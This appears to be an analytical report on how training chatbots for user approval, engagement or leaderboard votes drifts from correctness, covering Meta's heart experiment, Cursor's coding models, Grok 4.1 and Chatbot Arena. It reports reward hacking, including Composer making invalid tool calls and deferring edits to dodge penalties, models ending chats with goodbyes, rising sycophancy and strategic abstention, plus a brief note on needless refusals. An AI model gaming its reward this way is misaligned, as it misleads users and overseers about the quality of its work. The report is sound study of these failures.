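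Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply this kind of analysis to correctness itself. They treat the rewards of right and wrong answers as two bell curves. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy first rises with N and then falls towards zero. Wrong answers catch up at roughly

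N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²))

Suppose a reward model scores right answers 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, and the right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one in a pool of about 7 answers. If it is 1.25, that takes a pool of about 3,000. A reward model can therefore pick the right answer from most pairs, which is how it is usually tested, and still pick wrong answers from a large pool.

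Collecting more preference data increases the achievable gain, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over this 500-fold range. In the paper's theory, the amount of drift a developer should allow also grows only with the logarithm of the data, so a company with ten times as many ratings can safely optimise only a little harder.

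Over-optimisation still occurs with recent models and methods. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a Qwen3 model on medical questions, using an AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the training judge's score had reached 72%, while the stronger judge's had fallen to about 28%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. If the training judge were only too lenient by a fixed amount, its scores would be higher throughout but would still rise and fall with the stronger judge's, so leniency of that kind alone can't explain the divergence. Neither judge was human, however.

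*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model, after training on a proxy reward, got 141 of 320 test questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also became longer and used more legal jargon. The paper describes the behaviour as strategic abstention, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the model declining to commit to an answer.

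Sometimes approval rises while correctness stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a defect-finding system in which an automatic process rewrote the model's instructions to score better with an AI judge. One rewrite raised the judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

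### When the mechanism does not operate

An imperfect reward doesn't always do harm. Wahi points out that if a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, the ranking stays correct and best-of-N works as intended. The harm depends on whether the errors favour a particular kind of answer.

If the reward tracks correctness, the same optimisation improves the model. Swapping the two rewards in the muscle example, so that correction earns 1.0 and agreement 0.5, raises accuracy from 70% to 86% at β = 2 and 95% at β = 4. A developer can try to achieve this by penalising agreement with false beliefs, and Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop such agreement from increasing. For best-of-N, no reward model can do better than one that ranks every answer correctly, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). In reinforcement learning, though,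 a perfectly accurate reward model can produce a worse chat model than a less accurate reward model does.

Automatic checks, such as running code against tests, come closest to rewarding correctness, but only for what they check. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker that scores only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

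The mechanism also has little effect at first if the base model almost never agrees with the error. For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is how often the base model shows the trait, and this factor is close to zero when p is. If the model in the muscle example agreed only once in 1,000 answers, β = 4 would raise that to about 7 in 1,000. The risk is therefore greatest on questions where the base model's answers are already mixed. Enough pressure can still make a rare error common, since each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.65. At about β = 14, this model would agree half the time.

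## What happened when Meta trained chatbots on user reactions?

Meta has published two detailed accounts of training chat models on real users' behaviour. Han and colleagues used heart reactions directly in the reward and measured the effect on hearts. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on annotators' choices and gave user reactions a minor role, but they published benchmark scores for thirteen versions of their model.

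### The heart experiment

Han and colleagues first checked whether their heart classifier could predict users' reactions. They used it to score the answers of ten candidate models, none of them trained on hearts, to the same 10,000 prompts. The models' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta had seen when it A/B-tested them. The classifier could therefore forecast whether an ordinary new model would earn more hearts, but this test did not show whether the forecast would hold for a model trained to raise the score.

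Meta trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' heart reactions, then randomly assigned users of its assistant to one of them.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
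| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% is a relative rise. Users hearted 0.128% of messages, up from 0.1%, which is about one extra heart for every 3,600 messages. The classifier's average score rose by 18% for the moderate model and 33% for the aggressive one. These forecasts were both a little high, but within the margin of error.

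That margin is probably too narrow. Han and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals come to roughly 1% to 19% for the moderate model and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. The calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, but Meta randomised users, and one user can send many prompts. Some people leave hearts often and most never do, so repeated prompts from the same people provide less information than the same number of prompts from different people.

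The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per user and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user. The moderate model's gain stops being statistically significant if the variance is about 17% larger than Han and colleagues assumed. With ten prompts per user, a ρ of 0.02 would be enough to cause that. The aggressive model's gain would remain significant even if the variance were almost nine times as large as assumed, so it is very likely real, though its exact size is less certain.

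### What earned the extra hearts

Average answer length barely changed (+1% in the moderate model and −2% in the aggressive one), partly because Han and colleagues had made sure that the classifier's scores depended little on length. The main change was in tone. A sentiment classifier rated the new answers as more positive, and the researchers found more cheerfulness and exclamation marks in the examples they read. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

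The models also learned to end conversations. In one example, a user greeted the assistant partway through a conversation, and the answer with the high heart score was a goodbye, with "nice chatting" and "have a wonderful day" sentiments. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive model said goodbye after each message. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

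Han and colleagues call the farewells reward hacking. The farewells are the most visible flaw, but they can explain only a small part of the 28% gain. Messages containing "bye" received hearts twice as often in the training data. Even if the word itself caused that difference, adding it to another 2.1% of messages would raise the overall rate of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. A warmer tone is harder to judge than a misplaced goodbye, because someone who wants company may be right to prefer it.

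The helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose. Han and colleagues report drops of 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one, but only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful, not percentage changes. The aggressive model scored 0.25 below the baseline, which means that annotators should prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The moderate model scored 0.07 below the baseline, which lowers that figure to about 52%.

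Han and colleagues suggest that helpfulness fell because training for hearts left it a smaller share of a fixed training budget. The two objectives don't necessarily conflict, as the study generally found them positively correlated. If the weights set each objective's share of the budget, the share for helpfulness fell from 70% to 54%. An extra run with a third objective unrelated to either would have shown how much of the fall came from the smaller share alone.

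The helpfulness score also predicts human approval, but from annotators rather than users. In the experiment, users' approval rose while annotators' predicted approval fell, and neither measures correctness directly. Han and colleagues tested none of the three models on a public benchmark, so it is unknown whether the aggressive model became less accurate. They did find that the heart classifier seemed poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Training on such a classifier does little to reward accuracy.

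### A character chatbot and GPT-4o

Benchmark scores are available for the models behind Meta's AI characters. Nie and colleagues produced fifteen versions, V1 to V15, between March 2024 and March 2025. Annotators chatted with a character, saw two answers at each turn and chose the more engaging one. A reward model trained on these choices then guided most of the optimisation.

Nie and colleagues built the seventh version, V7, from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but it did much worse than Llama 3 70B on several benchmarks. It scored 17.5 points lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 19.4 points lower on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. On both, it scored below the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

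| | Llama 3 70B | V2 | V7 | V14 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.0 | 35.4 | 50.5 | 58.7 | 76.6 |
| MBPP | 86.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 55.8 | 87.8 |
| GPQA | 46.7 | 26.5 | 39.3 | 44.2 | 53.6 |
| MMLU | 83.6 | 72.3 | 79.5 | 84.5 | 89.1 |
| GSM8K | 95.1 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
| Human win rate against GPT-4o | – | 38.5% | 46.2% | – | – |

In conversation, though, V7 came close to GPT-4o. Annotators chatted with both models at once, and after each turn one of the two answers, chosen at random, became part of the conversation so that the history didn't favour either model. They preferred V7's answer 46.2% of the time, which puts it only about 26 points behind on the chess-style scale used in public rankings. GPT-4o's lead on the benchmarks was much larger, at 26 percentage points on MATH and 21 on MBPP.

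This is a clear gap between user preference and benchmark scores, and much of it has an innocent explanation. People who want to chat with a fictional character don't need it to solve competition maths. V7 was also better than earlier versions at staying in character, which the standard benchmarks don't test. In chats where people mildly challenged the model to break character, an AI judge found that V2 violated its character's instructions 26.6% of the time and V7 7.5%.

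The order of events weakens the case that training for engagement made the model worse at maths and code. Between V2 and V7, the win rate against GPT-4o rose by nearly eight points, and almost every benchmark score rose too. Nie and colleagues describe the scores as generally stable, but in their appendix, MATH rises from 35.4 to 50.5 and GPQA from 26.5 to 39.3. The scores were furthest below Llama's at the start, and by V14 the model had overtaken Llama 3 70B on MMLU.

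Part of that recovery was deliberate, as Nie and colleagues mixed Llama's general training examples into their own data to protect benchmark performance. The early versions may also have started from weaker models, since Llama 3.1, which they name as their starting point, only came out in July 2024. MBPP is the exception to the recovery, but its scores are erratic. They fell from 64.8 in V4 to 54.8 in V5, then rose to 65.2 in V6, so something other than programming ability, such as the format of the answers, may be affecting them.

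Thumbs-up data is even less likely to have caused the lower scores. Meta released V7 a week before the product's public launch, and had tested earlier versions on only small numbers of outside users. Even in later versions, Meta used thumbs-up predictions only to help select training examples. Meta also doesn't report how Llama 3 70B itself would have done against GPT-4o in the same conversations. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much approval the model gained as its scores fell.

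### Why version 12 failed

After the launch, Meta compared new versions in seven-day A/B tests using two measures of engagement. Breadth is the share of days on which the average user engaged with the product. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among people who engaged. V11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

V12 clearly didn't deliver the continued improvement that a reward model trained on conversations with real users had predicted. The reward model scored V12's answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, the highest win rate of any version. But depth fell by 2.9%, give or take 2.7 points, so the fall may have been very small. Breadth hardly changed.

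Another reward model, trained on conversations collected inside the company, had scored V12's answers higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chat model towards kinds of answers that the first reward model couldn't score reliably. This is over-optimisation as Gao and colleagues described it, with real users in place of the simulated "gold" raters.

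V14 had a win rate of 68.1% and still raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%, so the high win rate alone can't have been V12's problem. V12 stood out because the two reward models disagreed by 27 points on it, compared with 11 points for V14. Nie and colleagues treat both a large disagreement and an unusually high win rate as warnings, and they adopted a ceiling on the win rate after V12.

Their tests of the reward models show how easily this could happen. One model, trained on preferences collected up to 18 November 2024, a week before V12's release, picked the annotator's choice in 63% of the latest interactive comparisons. On the next batch, from late December, its accuracy was only 55%, barely better than guessing. Nie and colleagues don't say whether this reward model was used to train V12, but a model that is close to chance on slightly newer conversations is an unreliable guide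 once training changes how the chatbot writes.

Benchmark scores would not have revealed V12's failure, because most of them barely changed while engagement fell. Between V11 and V12, MATH stayed at 58.3 and MMLU went from 85.2 to 85.1. MBPP dropped by seven points, but it had changed by more than that before. A version with the opposite fault, like the model in the muscle example, would have passed Meta's engagement tests.

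Some of the engagement gains also came from image generation rather than better answers. Nie and colleagues estimate that adding it in V9 raised breadth by 1.7%, nearly all of that version's gain. In V10, the model also began offering images without being asked.

A habit that looks like reward hacking can have another cause. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so that it couldn't reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chat model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The reward model might also have given higher scores to cheerful wording that tends to come with emojis, which removing the emojis wouldn't prevent.

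### Coding assistants and the accept button

Programmers' responses to code suggestions are more useful feedback than heart reactions. An assistant such as GitHub Copilot suggests code as programmers type, and they accept the suggestion or ignore it. The editor can also check whether accepted code is still there a few minutes later. Several companies have trained or selected models using these signals, and their experience shows how an approval rate can rise without the model writing better code.

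GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A programmer will accept a closing bracket, but it saves almost no work. GitHub therefore began to track how many accepted characters people kept. A newer model raised that figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. GitHub also gives results on a code-completion benchmark, but it compares the new model with a small OpenAI model instead of its own predecessor, so the results don't show whether benchmark scores rose along with the user figures.

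Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Tab model directly on accepted and rejected suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

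The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and possible further edits elsewhere in the code.

The new Tab model had a 28% higher acceptance rate and made 21% fewer suggestions. Multiplying 1.28 by 0.79 gives 1.01, so if both figures describe comparable use, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. Nearly all the improvement in the rate came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. Fewer unwanted suggestions help programmers concentrate, but most coding benchmarks require an answer to every problem and give no credit for withholding a bad one.

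A company can get a similar effect without retraining the model that writes the code. In A/B tests for *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), acceptance rates rose when a separate filter selected which suggestions to show. Each group had only 62 to 151 users, and the filter also removed code that wouldn't compile.

Cursor has since applied live training to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version trained on user responses every five hours. In an A/B test, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also arrived 10.3% sooner, which may have pleased users regardless of the code's quality. Cursor runs its own benchmark before each release to check for serious regressions,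 but the announcement doesn't include the scores.

Composer found two ways to exploit the reward. Cursor originally threw out any training example in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by responding with clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Responses from Meta's heart-trained models, by contrast, contained fewer questions. The number of questions didn't reliably reflect what the user needed in either case.

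### When the two measures disagree

Microsoft has published a fuller set of user and benchmark results for Copilot in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). An AI judge, not users' clicks, supplied the training reward, so the results aren't evidence of what training on clicks does, but they show that user and benchmark results can be only loosely related.

Microsoft wanted to replace two models, one for completing code and one for editing it, with a single model. On a benchmark that removes several lines from a program and runs automatic checks on the repaired program, the new model scored 82.3%, compared with 75.9% for the old editing model. But when Microsoft replaced both old models with the new one, programmers dismissed 12% more suggestions and kept 13% fewer characters of suggested code. The benchmark comparison left out the old completion model, which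 may explain some of the mismatch.

Microsoft then changed how the editor requested and displayed suggestions. In a new A/B test against the old pair, the same model had 10% fewer dismissals, and the loss of retained code was no longer statistically significant. One change stopped suggestions the user had ignored from reappearing in another form. Tested separately with the model held fixed, this change cut dismissals by 22%, which shows that a user metric can improve substantially without any change to the model.

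Across 20 candidate models, higher scores on that multi-line test went with slightly more retained code, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.36. Microsoft calculated the correlations separately for its two phases of development. None was statistically significant, but each phase had at most ten experiments, so even a strong relationship could have gone undetected. Two early candidates met all the numerical targets, but testers then found that they put code in the wrong place, duplicated it and interrupted too often.

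Grok 4.1 is the closest match to the pattern in this report's title. In November 2025, xAI quietly gave some users early builds of the chatbot and ran blind comparisons on live traffic. Users preferred the new model to the previous one 64.78% of the time. But according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), both Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 scored 87% on a multiple-choice biology test. Between the two models, accuracy rose from 60% to 61% on a harder virology test and fell from 47% to 37% on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. The rate of sycophantic answers rose from 7% to 19% when the model reasoned before answering, and to 23% when it didn't.

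These figures fit the idea that a model can become much more popular without knowing more, but they don't establish it. The benchmarks in the model card mostly test knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, and few users ask about that. The previous model in the live comparison may have been a different version of Grok 4 from the one in the model card. xAI also used advanced AI models as reward models for qualities such as style and personality, so users' clicks may have contributed little to the result.

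## How much of a preference win is style, and can leaderboards be fooled by it?

Companies rarely publish the answers that won their internal tests, so outsiders can't see what users liked about them. Public voting sites release some of their votes along with the answers. Researchers can use this data to check whether longer or more cheerful answers tend to win, and to estimate how models would rank if they all wrote in the same style.

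In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, surprised many people in the field by reaching the top three of Chatbot Arena. Lambert read through its battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reports in Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* that GPT-4o-mini wrote in lists with many line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. A win rate doesn't separate the lists, which are a matter of style, from the needless refusals, which are real failures.

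### Adding style to the formula

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. It puts differences in style into the Bradley-Terry formula alongside the models' scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)))

Here a and b are the models' scores, as before. Each d measures how far the two answers differ in one feature, and the matching γ measures how strongly that difference goes with winning. Li and colleagues used four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. They measured length differences relative to the total:

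d = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

A 40-token answer against a 20-token one gives 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. They then rescaled the features so their coefficients could be compared.

The fit can separate a model's score from its style because each model's answers vary in length. If A beats B mostly when A's answer is unusually long, the length term accounts for part of A's advantage, but A's score stays high if it wins just as often with short answers.

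Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer on this measure. A's log-odds of winning are therefore 0.405. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, estimated a length coefficient of 0.238 for Chatbot Arena. Subtracting it leaves 0.167, a win rate of 54%, so length would account for more than half of A's lead.

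With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama 3.1 405B came third.

### Which features go with winning?

Chen and colleagues found that length mattered most on Chatbot Arena, with a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. Emoji count made almost no difference once they controlled for everything else.

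They also used a Gemini model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These raw figures overstate the effect of a positive tone, because the very positive answers may also have been longer or come from better models. In the regression, every coefficient for tone was far smaller than the one for length, though the negative effect of a negative tone (−0.043) was larger than the positive effect of any kind of formatting. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and prefer the answer that does.

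In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. They estimated how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it scores one standard deviation higher than its rival on a feature. All their figures in this table control for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
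|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have headings, lists and bold text together, so the estimate for a feature tested alone also reflects the others. Lists, for example, have no statistically clear association with winning in the last column. Bold text and varied vocabulary (the share of different words in each stretch of 50) had the most stable associations. Zilinskas and colleagues scaled their features differently from Li and colleagues, so the smaller figure for length doesn't show that French voters care less about length.

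An 11% increase in the odds turns an even match into a 52.6% win rate, and a model that habitually uses more bold text gets this small advantage in nearly every comparison. The advantage comes to about 18 points on the chess-style scale, and leading models are often closer together than that. When Zilinskas and colleagues corrected for all the features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, even though the corrected scores still correlated at 0.93 with the originals.

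Some details suggest that voters were responding to more than decoration. One standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning when both answers were fairly short, but only 6% higher odds when both were long, as one would expect if very short answers leave things out. Code blocks went with winning on programming tasks (+13%) and losing on writing tasks (−6%), so voters seem to have liked them where they were useful. However, Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks with simple keyword rules that nobody had validated.

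The association between bold text and winning fell from 16% to 3% in conversations with more than one turn, while the figure for varied vocabulary barely changed. People who continue a conversation may read more carefully, but they also choose whether to continue, perhaps based on the first answers.

### Does removing style leave quality?

Style control can correct a bias or remove a real merit, and we can't tell which from the votes alone. Models that voters prefer also tend to format more, with a correlation of 0.60 in the French data. This could be because formatting wins votes or because better models organise their answers better.

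Zilinskas and colleagues found that correcting the French ranking for style did not bring it closer to benchmark results. It should have done so if style simply distorted a ranking of ability. Across 38 models, the original ranking had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure built from benchmarks. The correlation was 0.70 after correcting for formatting, and 0.64 after also correcting for length and language. The corresponding correlations with GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of the GPQA science benchmark, were 0.75, 0.74 and 0.66.

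Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks that had enough models in common, though none of the changes was statistically clear. The comparison also left out two models whose ranks changed sharply with style control, because neither had a matching entry in the Epoch index. When Zilinskas and colleagues switched on style control on the live French leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium fell from 2nd to 28th.

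*RSI Arena* (2026) gives similar results for ten models, based on 795 votes. Controlling for style cut the spread of their ratings from 365 points to 208, so much of the difference between them was associated with style. But the correlation between ratings and benchmark progress barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72. Typical answer length also remained strongly correlated with ratings, at 0.78 before the correction and 0.72 after it. Either the correction missed part of the length effect or the better models also wrote more, and ten models are too few to tell which.

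In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji describe an early experiment in which crowd workers, experts and language models judged answers with planted flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is stronger evidence of a bias than any regression on votes, because the researchers knew which answers were wrong.

### Language-model judges share the bias

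Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many automated tests use a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval, one of the best known, the judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Early versions heavily favoured long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Dubois and colleagues, fits a regression to the judge's choices that includes the difference in length, then estimates the win rate the model would have if both answers were equally long. Li and colleagues adapted this idea for Chatbot Arena.

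Dubois and colleagues found that correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The Arena ranking was not corrected for length at the time, and its voters also liked long answers. The closer match therefore suggests that AlpacaEval's judge had a stronger preference for length than the voters did.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared people and a judge directly on 10,000 pairs of answers. For each trait, the researchers calculated a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means that an annotator's choices are no more related to the trait than expected by chance.

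| Trait of the chosen answer | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.15–0.16 | 0.16–0.17 | 0.21 |

If one answer in every pair was clearly wordier, a score of 0.30 would mean choosing the wordier answer 65% of the time, and 0.38 would mean 69%. The judge had the strongest preferences throughout, but its preference on wordiness was only slightly stronger than the non-experts'. Experts had weaker preferences than either, but in the same direction. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and newer judges may behave differently.

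AI judges and human voters have similar tastes, so a judge can predict votes well without measuring correctness. In *RSI Arena*, the benchmark that most closely matched the human ratings was WildBench, which uses an AI judge to score chat answers. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.95, compared with 0.77 for GPQA. But *Style Outweighs Substance* found that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. When a model improves with both voters and an AI judge, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the same change in style could have impressed both.

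Agreement with human voters isn't always that close either. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked models by having a judge compare each of them with one fixed opponent. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with Chatbot Arena was between 0.43 and 0.51, depending on the opponent. If there are no ties, the two rankings put a pair of models in the same order 71% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

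### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and announced an LMArena score of 1417, enough for second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* notes that the announcement attributed this score to an "experimental chat version". Meta described this version as "optimized for conversationality", and it was not the model that people could download. The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

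LMArena published the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. That version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', and they often included emoticons. The votes record which answers people chose, but not whether they chose them because of the emoticons.

Findeis and colleagues gave the published prompts to the released version of Maverick and had an AI annotator compare its answers with those of the experimental version. The experimental version was wordier in at least 97% of pairs. Almost as consistently, it was more enthusiastic, engaged more with the user and used more bold and italic text. It was also slightly worse at following the format the user asked for. Because they compared answers rather than votes, their results show what Meta changed but not how much each change affected votes.

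Style control only moved the experimental version from second place to fifth, with a score of 1307, although it should have exposed a model like this. Fifth place is still far above 32nd. The drop from 1417 to 1307 doesn't measure how much style helped, because the correction changes every model's score and only the differences between models matter. Chen and colleagues' version of the correction, which also covers emojis and tone, moved it down too, but a count of headings and tokens can't capture everything that makes an answer engaging. The experimental version may also have been better in ways unrelated to style. Many models had nearly the same score, so a modest difference could move a model down many places.

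The Maverick case is weaker evidence of a preference-benchmark gap than people often assume. Outsiders never had access to the experimental version, so there are no independent benchmark scores for it. The released version did quite well on benchmarks, scoring 49 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a little behind DeepSeek's V3, which scored 53. It did worse with voters than those scores suggested. The two versions' rankings do show that a company can greatly improve a model's place with voters by tuning it for conversation.

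Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on benchmark questions and blamed the uneven quality people had noticed on early technical problems at the services running the model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena also promised to tighten its rules.

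### Publishing the best of many scores

Meta had been testing many other versions in the weeks before that release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and others came from universities and non-profit institutes.

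A company that tests many variants and publishes only the highest score benefits from both luck and real differences between the variants. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds an error with the same standard deviation. The highest measured score will on average be about 28 points above the average variant's true score. Half of that gap is luck, and the rest is real because voters would continue to prefer the winner.

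Singh and colleagues simulated the total gain, which they give as about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for 10 in another. To produce those gains, the variants' measured scores would need standard deviations of roughly 27 and 65 points, respectively. Arena objected that the simulation's spread was arbitrary and unrelated to Arena's own data. It estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in.

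In a real test, Singh and colleagues also entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can pick the higher score benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably wasn't all luck.

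Arena is right that new votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck. If it keeps the old votes in the calculation, an inflation of 11 points after 3,000 votes would fall to about 5.5 after another 3,000. New votes don't remove the rest of the gain, and Arena argues that they shouldn't, because part of its purpose is to help companies find their best model. But "best" here means best at winning votes. If the variants differ mainly in length, tone and formatting, a company that keeps the top scorer is doing best-of-N selection on style, using real voters instead of a reward model.

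### Training on Arena data

Companies that enter more models also see more of what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To find out how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. They tested each copy on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

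| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 points on the chess-style scale, while the knowledge score stayed slightly below where it began. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena and don't carry over to general ability.

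The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. MMLU mostly tests knowledge that a model picks up in pre-training, so a short round of fine-tuning would be unlikely to raise the score, however useful the examples. A test of reasoning or instruction following would have been more informative. The MMLU score was lowest with 30% Arena data, not 70%, so it didn't fall steadily as the share of Arena data rose. Singh and colleagues trained each mixture only once.

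Arena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human votes, so a gain there is weak evidence about performance on the live leaderboard. The objection has some force, given what is known about how style affects judges. Singh and colleagues didn't report a win rate corrected for length, and some of the gain could come from answers whose style GPT-4o tends to rate higher. The model also learned by imitating examples rather than from votes, so the result shows the value of training on the right kind of conversation, not the effect of optimising for approval. Larger models, which already handle such prompts well, might gain less.

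### Arena's rules and rankings in 2026

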